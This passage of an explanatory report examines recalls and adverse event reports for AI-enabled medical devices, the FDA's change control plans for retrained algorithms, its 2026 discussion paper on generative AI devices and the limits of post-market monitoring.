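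Under the team's model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.84 and 3.52. Devices with missing information could therefore have a recall rate anywhere from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. The range includes 1, which would mean no difference, but also 2.8, so the result does not contradict Lee's. (Odds ratios and hazard ratios are similar when recalls are rare.) The interval is wide because each group had only 13 recalls.

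Ren and colleagues still list missing information among the factors that raise the risk. They required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, which allows up to a 20% chance that the effect is zero or in the opposite direction. They did not list devices whose documents stated that there was no study, although the raw recall rate for those devices was slightly higher.

Hardware probably explains part of Lee's larger figure. Scanners have motors, locks and cables that can fail, and makers can often get a new scanner cleared without a clinical study because it resembles an older one. The lack of a study may therefore partly indicate that the product is a machine. Hardware may also help explain Lee's finding that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls, because large companies tend to make the machines. Lee and colleagues suggest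 that investors press publicly traded companies to launch quickly. Large companies may also have better systems for collecting complaints.

However, Ren's figure could be too low because the team also adjusted for whether each device had adverse event reports or safety notices. For example, poor testing might let a confusing product onto the market, where users make mistakes with it, hospitals report the mistakes and the maker recalls it. Adjusting for the reports would then remove part of the harm done by poor testing from the estimate. The true effect may well lie between the two estimates.

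The number of patients in clinical trials was the most useful predictor in *PROACTIVE-AI*, a later tool for predicting recalls. This result adds little evidence because the developers built the tool on Lee's dataset, though they present it as agreement between two independent methods.

Tinglong Dai, the senior researcher on Lee's team, told MedTech Dive that companies skip clinical studies because nobody requires them, and that this is one of the main causes of the recalls. Dai suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker has no public clinical data or other proof that the device works. The rule could reduce recalls only where testing on patients would have revealed the problem.

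### What was wrong with the recalled devices

Many of the problems in the recall records have nothing to do with a learned component. By November 2024, makers had recalled 40 of the 691 AI-enabled devices cleared by July 2023, in a total of 113 recalls. One product accounted for 27 of these. Reasons for the recalls included lubricating grease that left marks on head scans, an ultrasound probe with a handle that could crack, and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing.

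Software caused 85 of the 113 recalls, but much of that software was conventional code rather than a learned model. Some programs flipped images left to right or brought up another patient's scan for comparison. After a partial electrical reset, one heart monitor could no longer report slow rhythms or pauses, a silent failure that didn't involve a neural network. Among the reasons recorded for the 40 devices, "low sensitivity" sounds most like an error in a learned component. A few others, such as incorrect measurements, could also be errors of this kind.

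Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to a delay or loss of function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical ones. These categories are too broad to show whether the AI model caused an event, since a diagnostic error can result from either a neural network misreading a scan or a flipped image.

Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, compared the causes that the FDA recorded for different groups of devices with 510(k) clearance:

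| Recorded cause | AI-enabled devices (162 recalls) | Software-related devices (9,639) | 510(k) devices not listed as AI-enabled (43,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| All software causes | 46% | 39% | 9% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Design or control of manufacturing and other processes | 14% | 7% | 13% |
| Maker still investigating | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Changes to software, labels, suppliers or processes | 7% | 5% | 5% |

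Software causes a far larger share of recalls among AI-enabled devices than among medical devices in general, as one would expect of products that depend on software. The share is only seven percentage points higher than among other software-related devices. That gap could turn out larger, because makers were still investigating nearly a quarter of the recalls of AI-enabled devices. If software caused all of those, its share would rise from 46% to 69%.

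Chen and colleagues attribute many of the recalls to unstated assumptions in the algorithms, such as diagnostic thresholds. Their data cannot show this, because the FDA's list of 42 causes has no entry for an algorithm's accuracy or its training data. If a network missed tumours in patients unlike those in its training data, the FDA would probably file the recall under software design, the same category that covers software that flips an image.

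The researchers also emphasise that 7% of the recalls were attributed to changes. That is 11 of 162 recalls, while the 5% rate for other devices would give about eight, and chance could easily produce that difference. The label also misses many recalls that changes caused, as the Accolade recalls showed.

### Injury and malfunction reports up to 2021

From January 2015 to October 2021, the FDA received at least 266 adverse event reports on 25 devices that use machine learning, according to their makers or FDA documents. In 218 of the reports (82%), the problem arose while the device was acquiring data, before any algorithm had analysed it. Usually the device captured no data because a part broke or moved unexpectedly, or a scan stopped halfway. In 15 of the 218 cases, the device captured faulty data, such as images with a portion cut off.

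Of the 266 reports, only 25 (9%) described an algorithm giving a wrong result. But 184 concerned a single model of mammography machine with mechanical trouble. Without that machine, algorithm errors could make up as much as 30% of the reports, so the 9% figure depends heavily on one product.

Some of the 25 algorithm errors may not have come from a learned component either. One program uses a heart scan to calculate how well blood flows through narrowed arteries. After a patient's heart attack, it first gave values of 0.83 and 0.92 for two arteries, which suggested no serious narrowing. A second analysis gave less than 0.50 and 0.74, and the patient needed an emergency procedure. The program traces the arteries with machine learning and calculates the flow with a conventional physics model, so the error could have been in either step.

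Only 18 reports described mistakes in using the devices, but 10 of those involved harm to a patient. Of the 248 reports of problems in the device itself, 33 involved harm, so reports of mistakes in use were about four times as likely to involve harm. This may simply be because people are more inclined to report a mistake after it has hurt someone.

Five of these reports concerned people who were having heart attacks while a home heart recorder showed a normal rhythm. The recorder can detect certain rhythm disorders but not heart attacks, as the maker states in the instructions. At least one person delayed going to hospital because of the reading. The maker called these use errors, as Abbott had done when clinicians unplugged a heart pump's cable too early, but both makers could have foreseen the mistakes.

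### Reports since 2021

Reuters reporters found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on a 1,357-entry version of the agency's list of AI-enabled devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

By comparison, the FDA received 59,545 reports on pacemakers, defibrillators and their accessories in 2025 alone. AI-enabled devices may fail less often, or their failures may hurt fewer people or be harder to notice.

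The 8% is also an uncertain measure of how often the AI was at fault. The person filing a report can mention software when the problem is an ordinary frozen screen, or describe a missed diagnosis without mentioning software because they did not know how the device reached its answer.

Reuters also cited Lee's finding that 43% of recalls came within a year, and described this as about twice the recall rate of similar devices. The doubling refers to how early the recalls came, not how often makers recalled AI-enabled devices.

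One report from June 2025 describes an error that probably came from a learned component. It alleged that Sonio Detect, a program that labels parts of the fetus on prenatal ultrasound scans, had mislabelled body parts. The report mentioned no patient harm. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, said that the report did not indicate a safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. A mislabelled limb is easier to notice than most errors from learned components because the label appears next to the picture.

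### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The best-known reports concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi's software now used machine learning. According to the company, the new function identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

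TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after the change. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured from late 2021 to November 2025, mostly after the system allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. In one case fluid from around the brain leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

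Reports about the system rose from fewer than three a year to about 25. If its failure rate and surgeons' reporting rate had stayed the same, surgeons would have had to use it about nine times as often to produce that increase. Sales may have grown quickly, and nobody can tell whether the failure rate changed without knowing the number of operations. The share of reports involving an injury changed little, from one in eight to about one in ten.

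It is also unclear whether the learned component could have caused the alleged errors. TruDi was a navigation system before 2021, so it presumably tracked instruments with older technology. If the display showed an instrument in the wrong place, that older tracking may have been at fault. But the update that added machine learning could have introduced a fault into the tracking software, just as other updates have broken functions that nobody meant to change. In that case, adding AI would have caused the injuries even if the network made no mistakes.

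Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon in Fort Worth used a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a clot. Ralph spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of the skull to make room for the swelling brain. More than a year later, Ralph still had trouble walking without a brace.

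Donna Fernihough had the same type of operation in May 2023 and had a stroke that day, after damage to a carotid artery. Her suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool, lowered its safety standards to release it quickly, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations because a court order keeps the supporting material secret.

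The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both patients, so the two strokes are weaker evidence about the device than strokes in patients of unconnected surgeons would be.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and any injury.

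Court cases have so far made little evidence public. In August 2023 a patient named Ralph asked a Texas court for access to evidence before suing over a sinus operation with an AI component (Bishop, *AI Litigation Update*). The trial court made an order in Ralph's favour, but in June 2024 an appeals court directed it to withdraw the order (Justice Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). Ralph's lawsuit was still in progress when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

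### Missed rhythms in implanted heart monitors

Reuters also found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's LINQ implanted heart monitors, which use a neural network to screen out false alarms, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. None of the reports mentioned an injury.

Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 cases and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other cases to data display problems and told the FDA that some came from "user confusion". It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. Medtronic acknowledges in its product literature that the network can misclassify real abnormal rhythms and pauses.

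Even the one confirmed miss may not have been the network's error. An episode reaches the network only if the monitor's written rule flags it first, and Medtronic did not say in its statement whether the rule or the network failed. The 16 reports also cover only cases in which somebody suspected a miss.

Windecker and colleagues counted six implanted devices among the 903 AI-enabled devices they studied. All six had 510(k) clearance, and makers had recalled two of them. The researchers call this a substantial proportion, but with only six devices, the underlying recall rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

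### Which patterns from implants recur

Several patterns from the implant record have already recurred in AI-enabled devices. Ordinary software and hardware faults got through review before sale, and many led to a recall soon afterwards. A few products accounted for a large share of the recalls and reports. Users also made dangerous mistakes that the maker could have foreseen, as clinicians did with the SynchroMed pump.

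Ren and colleagues write that problems with use "most often triggered recalls". They counted 31 devices with such a problem in an adverse event report or a European safety notice, and makers had recalled 12 of them. Makers had also recalled 11 of the 38 devices with a software problem in those sources. The two recall counts differ by only one device, and the data show only that a problem occurred at some point, not that it led to the recall.

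How the faults were found is harder to compare. Of the 43 recalled devices in the same study, 22 had no matching adverse event report or safety notice. The makers may have found these faults through their own tests, or through complaints that they did not have to report. The researchers may also have missed some reports because they searched by product and company name. Both studies measure the time from clearance to recall, so they cannot show how long a maker knew about a fault before acting, and that delay was the main failure in the Guidant case.

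It is also unclear how often changes made after release cause problems in AI-enabled devices. The FDA once traced 79% of software recalls to such changes, but nobody has repeated that analysis for AI-enabled devices. TruDi is an example only if the update caused the rise in reports.

There is almost no evidence in either direction about errors specific to learned components. An outsider would need to know whom the maker tested a network on to detect that it works worse for one group of patients. The FDA's public summaries did not describe the patients' demographic characteristics for 660 of the 691 AI-enabled devices cleared by July 2023. Only three devices had summaries that reported patient outcomes.

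The FDA also has fewer specialists to look for such errors. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its units were laid off or chose to leave in 2025. These scientists had tried to make devices' algorithms fail and checked whether performance declined over time. A government spokesperson said the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI-enabled devices as to any other product and continues to recruit.

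## Approving algorithms that change after sale

When the FDA authorizes a device, it relies on tests of one version of the software. If a learned component later changes, patients depend on a version that those tests did not cover. How much this matters depends on what changes, how often, and whether anyone checks the new version before patients use it.

### Four kinds of algorithm

A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. Abbott's network for rechecking pauses in heart monitor recordings is an example.

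A maker can also retrain a network on new data and release it as a new version, so patients get a different network after each release even though each version is locked. In February 2020 the FDA authorized Caption Guidance, software that helps staff point an ultrasound probe at the heart, together with a plan for later changes. New versions of AI-enabled devices are common, but not all contain a retrained network.

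Some algorithms, such as the one in the iLet insulin pump, adjust a few settings to each patient while their main rules stay fixed. Users enter roughly how large a meal is instead of counting carbohydrates, and the pump uses later glucose readings to adjust its estimate of how much insulin they need.

An algorithm that changes after sale is easier to review when the rule for changing it is locked. Suppose a simplified pump starts by giving a patient 0.8 units of insulin an hour overnight. Whenever glucose stays high for three nights, the pump raises the rate by 5%, up to a maximum of 1.2 units an hour. Two patients with the same glucose reading can get different doses from identical pumps, but because the rule is locked, an engineer with a patient's full history can reproduce every dose. The maker can also test the rule on thousands of simulated patients before sale.

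The upper limit matters because the pump can learn from bad data. If a faulty sensor reads too high for a month, the pump will raise the dose to 1.2 units, 50% more than the patient started with, and without a limit it would keep raising it.

An algorithm could also keep learning from data pooled across patients. For example, a rhythm detector could retrain itself every night on the corrections clinicians made that day. Every morning, all its patients would depend on a network that no person had tested. The detector could also reinforce its own mistakes. If it discarded a recording of a real pause, no clinician would see the recording or correct the error, so the error would never enter the training data.

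No device of this last kind appears to be on sale in the United States. The FDA says it will consider automatic changes and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on them. But in all six examples in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer makes and tests each change before release.

### How a change control plan works

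In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, allowing the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. A maker that follows the plan can make the significant changes it covers without a new 510(k) clearance or PMA supplement. The law applies to all devices, with or without AI. The FDA had already accepted the first plans by 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

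FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the 2024 edition that August. It is not binding and keeps the same three parts for a plan.

In the first part, the maker describes each change it intends to make in enough detail to test it. The maker also states how often changes will come, whether they will be automatic, and whether every device will get the same ones. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, supporting a new sensor model, and improving performance in a particular group of patients. The changes may not alter the device's intended use.

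In one of the FDA's examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the maker has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. After retraining, the maker finds that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan does not cover prediction, so the maker needs a new application before it can advertise or release that function.

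The second part describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the component, test it and release it. The maker sets the pass threshold in advance. If a new version fails for a reason related to the planned change, the maker records the failure and does not release the version.

The third part is an impact assessment. The maker compares the device with and without each change, describes the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of several changes.

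Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker carries it out on its own. It updates the labelling, tells users what they need to know and keeps the test results on file. It must summarise the changes if it later applies to the FDA for something else, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again. Departing from the plan can make the device illegal to sell.

The law also limits how far unreviewed changes can spread to other products. A company seeking 510(k) clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a plan must use the version the FDA reviewed. It cannot use a version the maker later changed under the plan unless the FDA has since cleared that version.

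Patryk Dabek and colleagues found predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to Eglovitch (2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

### A rhythm detector retrained every year

Suppose a company has a network that rechecks the pauses flagged by an implanted heart monitor. The version the FDA reviewed keeps 98% of real pauses and removes 85% of false ones. The company wants to retrain it every year to remove more of the false ones. Its plan might look like this:

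| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Change | Retrain once a year on new recordings from the same models of monitor |
| Test set | 2,000 real and 2,000 false pauses, one per patient, from clinics that supplied no training data |
| Pass threshold for false pauses | Remove significantly more than the current version does |
| Pass threshold for real pauses | Keep a share whose 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 97% |
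| Release | Install on the company's servers, publish the new figures and notify clinics |
| Going back | Restore the previous version if experts find more than 12 real pauses in a month's sample of 1,000 discarded recordings |

If the new version keeps 1,960 of the 2,000 real pauses, or 98%, the interval runs from about 97.4% to 98.6% and the version passes that threshold. If it keeps 1,950, the interval starts at 96.8% and the version fails. To pass, the version must keep at least 1,954 real pauses, so it can lose at most 46.

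The condition for going back must also allow for some errors. If one flagged pause in five is real, about six in every 1,000 discarded recordings will be real pauses even when the network works as intended. The monthly count of these discarded real pauses would exceed 12 by chance less than 1% of the time.

The company can restore the old version within hours because the network runs on the company's servers. Restoring software inside an implant might require a clinic visit for each patient. Going back also might not help, because the old version may have stopped working well. For example, both versions could fail if the company has introduced a monitor that picks up a weaker signal. The FDA asks makers whether they will have a condition for going back, but does not require one in every plan.

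### Reusing the test set

Collecting 4,000 new recordings every year is expensive, so the company may want to reuse the same ones. The first danger is that it could release a version that passed by luck. A version that truly keeps only 97% of real pauses has a 3% or 4% chance of passing that threshold. If engineers train 20 such versions and test each on a fresh set of recordings, the chance that at least one will pass is about 50%. If they test all 20 on the same recordings, the chance is lower because the versions tend to make the same mistakes, but it is still well above 4%.

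Engineers can also tune the network to the test without meaning to cheat. Suppose they look at the 40 real pauses that the network lost and add similar recordings to the training data. Next year the network loses only 10, and its score rises from 98% to 99.5%. Some of that gain may be real, but the network has improved most on the kinds of recording in the test. It may still lose 2% of real pauses in new patients with other unusual signals.

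The recordings in an old test set also stop resembling those from current patients. A network could pass its test every year on recordings from 2026 while doing worse on recordings from the monitors that surgeons implant in 2031.

The FDA's guidance does not forbid reusing test data, but makers who plan to do so should explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about the test. They could add new recordings each year, or have a separate team run the test and report only whether the version passed. Neither precaution fully prevents the problem, because even pass-or-fail results reveal something about the test if engineers can try often enough.

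### A better average and a worse result for one group

A version can also pass on fresh data and still harm some patients. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 real pauses come from patients with heart failure:

| Patients | Real pauses tested | Lost by the old version | Lost by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| With heart failure | 200 | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 1,800 | 36 (2%) | 18 (1%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 (2.0%) | 38 (1.9%) |

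The new version keeps 1,962 real pauses, slightly more than before and well above the cut-off. But patients with heart failure are now five times as likely to have a real pause discarded.

Applying the same threshold to each group would address this, but it takes far more data. If a group has 200 real pauses, the interval around an unchanged result of 98% reaches down to about 96%, so a good version would fail. The group would need about 750 real pauses for a result of 98% to pass.

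A looser rule, allowing up to 10 lost pauses among the 200, would be more practical. It would almost always catch a rise to 10% and rarely reject a version that loses 2%, but it would usually miss a rise from 2% to 4%. It would also protect only the groups that the company had thought to name and could identify in its data.

Small losses can also accumulate. If the test allowed each yearly version to be one percentage point worse than the last, the network could lose five points in five years without failing. The FDA therefore asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and its predecessor. The fixed threshold of 97% in the example limits the total loss too.

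### Who decides that a change is safe

Supporters of these plans can point out that the maker commits to a pass threshold before it knows the result. A company that has spent a year on a new version has a strong incentive to choose the measure on which that version looks best, and a plan takes away much of that freedom. Plans can also bring patients fixes sooner. If a network works badly for women, for example, the maker can retrain it without waiting for another review. Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" for this reason.

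Each change made under a predetermined change control plan is one the FDA would otherwise have reviewed. The maker runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether the change falls within the plan. The FDA may not see the evidence unless it inspects the company or receives another application. Guidant's false statement to the agency about its defibrillator changes shows that a maker's account of a change is not always reliable.

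A plan may also miss harms that the manufacturer did not expect. Past updates have often caused harm outside the part of the system being changed, as when an update to Tandem's phone app drained the battery of its insulin pump. The FDA wants manufacturers to test the whole device after a change, but an accuracy test would not have revealed the battery drain unless someone had also thought to measure it.

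Both sides are partly right, because the FDA still decides what a new version must achieve, but the maker now decides whether it has achieved it. For routine retraining this may matter little, since a reviewer would mostly read the test report that the plan already requires. However, the FDA loses the chance to notice odd results, such as the heart failure figures in the table above. It could recover much of that chance by asking makers to send the report when they release the new version.

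Outsiders see even less of these plans than the FDA does. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a testing method, a plan for notifying users and an assessment of impact, and found all four for 72% of the plans, according to Eglovitch. The other plans may have contained the missing parts, but a hospital could not check. Among the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on new labelling or instructions, and only 30% included direct correspondence.

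### The August 2026 paper on generative AI

Such a plan is harder to write for a device that uses generative AI. The device can give different answers to the same question, and no test set covers everything a patient might type. The underlying model often belongs to another company, which may change it without asking the device's maker.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by 19 October. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it describes.

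Whether any generative AI device is already on the market depends on the definition. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) counts UpDoc's product, which follows up with patients between visits, as a language-model device that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics also describes the product as conversing with patients while following a fixed protocol internally, so the two accounts may differ mainly over what the clearance covered. Other products can reach patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from premarket authorization while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers phone therapy with an AI voice agent.

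The FDA proposes to rate the risk of each function by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy ranks low, but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. As Covington notes, the FDA does not say how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the existing device classes.

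The agency also asks how makers should detect and respond to changes in a model they do not own. A maker could rerun its tests after every update, but only if it knew about the update. It would need a contract that guarantees notice, or the right to stay on the old version. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including a commitment to announce updates.

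The most important question is whether the FDA should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in exchange for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version in one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm helps companies get AI-enabled devices cleared, so it has an interest in lighter review, but its point about single versions is sound. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

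The history of implants is one reason for that reluctance, because monitoring after sale relied largely on makers' reports and was often slow. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their AI products keep working well, but "that's not always happening." The exchange makes sense only if the maker must monitor from the first day and the FDA can see the results.

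### Judging a device as one would a clinician

Because nobody can test every possible conversation, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first run standard tests, which the agency calls benchmarking, on the finished device and not just the model inside it. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, including recognising emergencies, refusing requests outside the device's purpose, calculating doses, and giving consistent answers when a user rephrases a question.

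The maker would then check the device in conditions closer to real use. The maker could run it on past cases, have actors play patients, or let it work alongside clinicians who cannot see its answers. Riskier devices might need a full clinical study. Where a question has no single right answer, the device could be judged against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of "a median clinician in practice".

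The argument for this approach is that a device that accepts open-ended questions can be assessed much as doctors are. Examiners can't test a doctor on every patient the doctor might meet, so they test a sample of knowledge and skills, supervise the doctor's early work and infer the rest. Reviewers likewise can't test the device on every question, and a shared exam would let them compare products.

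Lenz objects that benchmarking and clinical checks are essentially the verification and validation testing that device makers already do, under new names. Lenz adds that the FDA does not explain how a maker should specify what a generative device must do, although the pass threshold has to come from that specification. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that perform a doctor's duties. DHInsights notes that it is unclear how a standard based on an average clinician would fit with liability for harm.

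Language models also differ from doctors in ways that matter for safety. An exam predicts a doctor's work partly because people who can answer hard questions seldom fail very easy ones, which may not be true of language models. If a doctor wrongly reassures a patient, the patient may see another doctor who makes different mistakes, but a second copy of the same model is likely to repeat the first one's error. A company can also replace a model overnight after it passes an exam, whereas a doctor remains the same person.

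Finally, if the exam questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and its score will then overstate its ability for the same reason that a score on a reused test set does. The FDA acknowledges this problem with public tests. Despite these objections, exams are probably better than letting each maker devise its own questions. But the objections are reasons to keep the questions secret, replace them often and repeat the exam after every change to the model.

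The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported rating risk in two ways but asked for refinements. It warned that a badly calibrated system could delay useful products or discourage investment.

### Guidance planned for fiscal 2027

On 1 October 2026 the FDA published its guidance priorities for the fiscal year starting that day, and it took comments on them until 30 November. It aims to finish its general guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers applications and management over a product's life and has been in draft since January 2025. It also plans to draft guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance on generative devices could still be years away. The FDA proposed change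 control plans for AI in a 2019 discussion paper but did not issue final guidance on them until December 2024.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, an independent assessor called a notified body must approve changes to a higher-risk device that could affect its safety or performance. Much like the American rule, the EU's AI Act does not require a new assessment when a system that continues to learn after sale changes in ways that the maker specified in advance and the assessor examined at the start. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due in August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. In Britain, makers still work under regulations from 2002, before such algorithms were common. The British regulator, the MHRA, agreed shared principles for change control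 plans with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies try out AI-enabled devices under its supervision. In October 2026 Newsroom America reported that the MHRA would present an approach covering a device's whole life and work more closely with the FDA.

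## Monitoring machine-learning components in use

The FDA judges a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Change control plans relax that expectation for changes the maker intends. They help less with distribution shift, which can make a network less accurate even when nobody has changed it. At present, the FDA would learn of such a decline mainly from adverse event reports.

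### How a missed rhythm becomes a report

When a heart monitor's network discards a recording of a real pause in the heartbeat, the FDA will hear of the error only if somebody discovers the pause, suspects the network rather than the patient's illness, and files a report. If clinicians discover 10% of such misses, suspect the device in 20% of those cases and report half of their suspicions, the FDA will hear of 1% of the misses. These numbers are invented, but 1% does not seem too pessimistic when the discarded recording never appears on anyone's screen. Failures of older implants usually had noticeable effects, such as fainting, and the reports about the TruDi system described injuries that no surgeon could overlook.

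The report must also contain enough detail for an investigator to work out the cause. "Monitor missed an arrhythmia" could describe a loose electrode, a badly chosen threshold or a network error. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%), but another 148 reports (35%) contained too little information to tell.

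### What 943 reports contained

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first systematic assessment of how the FDA monitors such devices after sale. They matched the FDA's list of these devices, which had about 950 entries at the time, to MAUDE, its database of adverse event reports. They ended up with 823 devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, a tiny fraction of the reports in the database.

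Two products accounted for 63% of the 943 reports. A system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples had 319, and a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app had 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their table does not support the 98% figure. The four types of device with the most reports account for 776, or 82%, so no four devices can account for more. Reports on AI-enabled devices may therefore be no more concentrated than reports on other devices.

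Reporters often left out basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI-enabled devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper gives 73% for the health professional field, but its counts are 610 of 943, which is 65%.) Since two products dominate the reports, these gaps may reflect two companies' reporting more than AI-enabled devices as a whole. They still matter because a network can work well in one hospital and badly in another, and an investigator cannot detect that difference without knowing where events happened.

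The category of an event (malfunction, injury or death) was often misleading too. Both reports filed as deaths concerned people who used the glucose monitor, and in both cases the relatives gave no reason to think the device was involved. One report filed as an injury involved HeartFlow, a program that estimates blood flow from heart scans. It had missed a serious narrowing, but the company traced the mistake to one of its analysts. The category could also understate a problem. A platform for watching patients' vital signs had only two reports, and in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

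### Errors that are not malfunctions

Some errors do not fit a system for reporting single events. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If the program gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but no single case shows this, so no doctor has an event to report.

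If emergency doctors don't find a program useful and stop looking at its warnings, they are unlikely to report a malfunction, and the FDA will not learn that a device it cleared no longer helps patients.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA a quarterly update if something relevant has changed. The update would cover significant new training data, changes in where and on whom hospitals use the device, and results for different groups of patients. Makers would also check whether the device gives similar patients similar answers. The researchers want better quality control of the reports, and an independent investigation of serious injuries and deaths before anyone files a report. They also support a label like the one on packaged food, describing the patients on whom the maker trained and tested the device.

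A label could warn a hospital that a device tested on middle-aged white men in New York may do worse on young black women in California, but it could not show that the device had become worse. The quarterly updates have a similar limit, because a maker cannot report a decline it has not noticed. The researchers acknowledge that the patients can change without the maker knowing.

### Whether few reports mean few failures

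The law firm Epstein Becker Green (2024) drew a more reassuring conclusion from much the same database. It found almost 600 reports on AI-enabled devices over about five years. Blood glucose tests, the type of AI-enabled device with the most reports, averaged about 21 per device per year. Medical devices of all kinds with at least one report in 2023 averaged 230, although a few products with very many reports raise that figure and the median was four. The firm saw no strong safety signal and no case for stricter review of AI-enabled devices. It argued that many of them had been on sale for five years or more, long enough for early signs of trouble to have appeared.

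*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only 5.2% of the AI-enabled devices cleared by July 2023 had any reported adverse events, a lower rate than for other devices with 510(k) clearance.

The law firm's argument is good for failures that people can see, because hospitals would have said so if these devices often froze, overheated or shut down. The argument is weak for silent failures, which could be common and still leave the count low.

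The products that attracted reports fit this explanation. More than half of the reports in the law firm's count concerned inaccurate results, and the glucose and microbe products were its two largest groups. A person who doubts a glucose reading can test again with another meter, and a laboratory can identify a microbe by a different method. Users of these products may report more errors because they can check the results. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers may instead be more diligent about reporting.

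### Reports compared with checked events

Without checking, a large drop in a detector's performance can go unnoticed. Suppose its sensitivity, the share of true events it catches, falls from 95% to 85%. Misses then rise from 100 to 300 per 2,000 true events. If 1% of misses lead to a report to the FDA, reports rise from one to three per 2,000 true events, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

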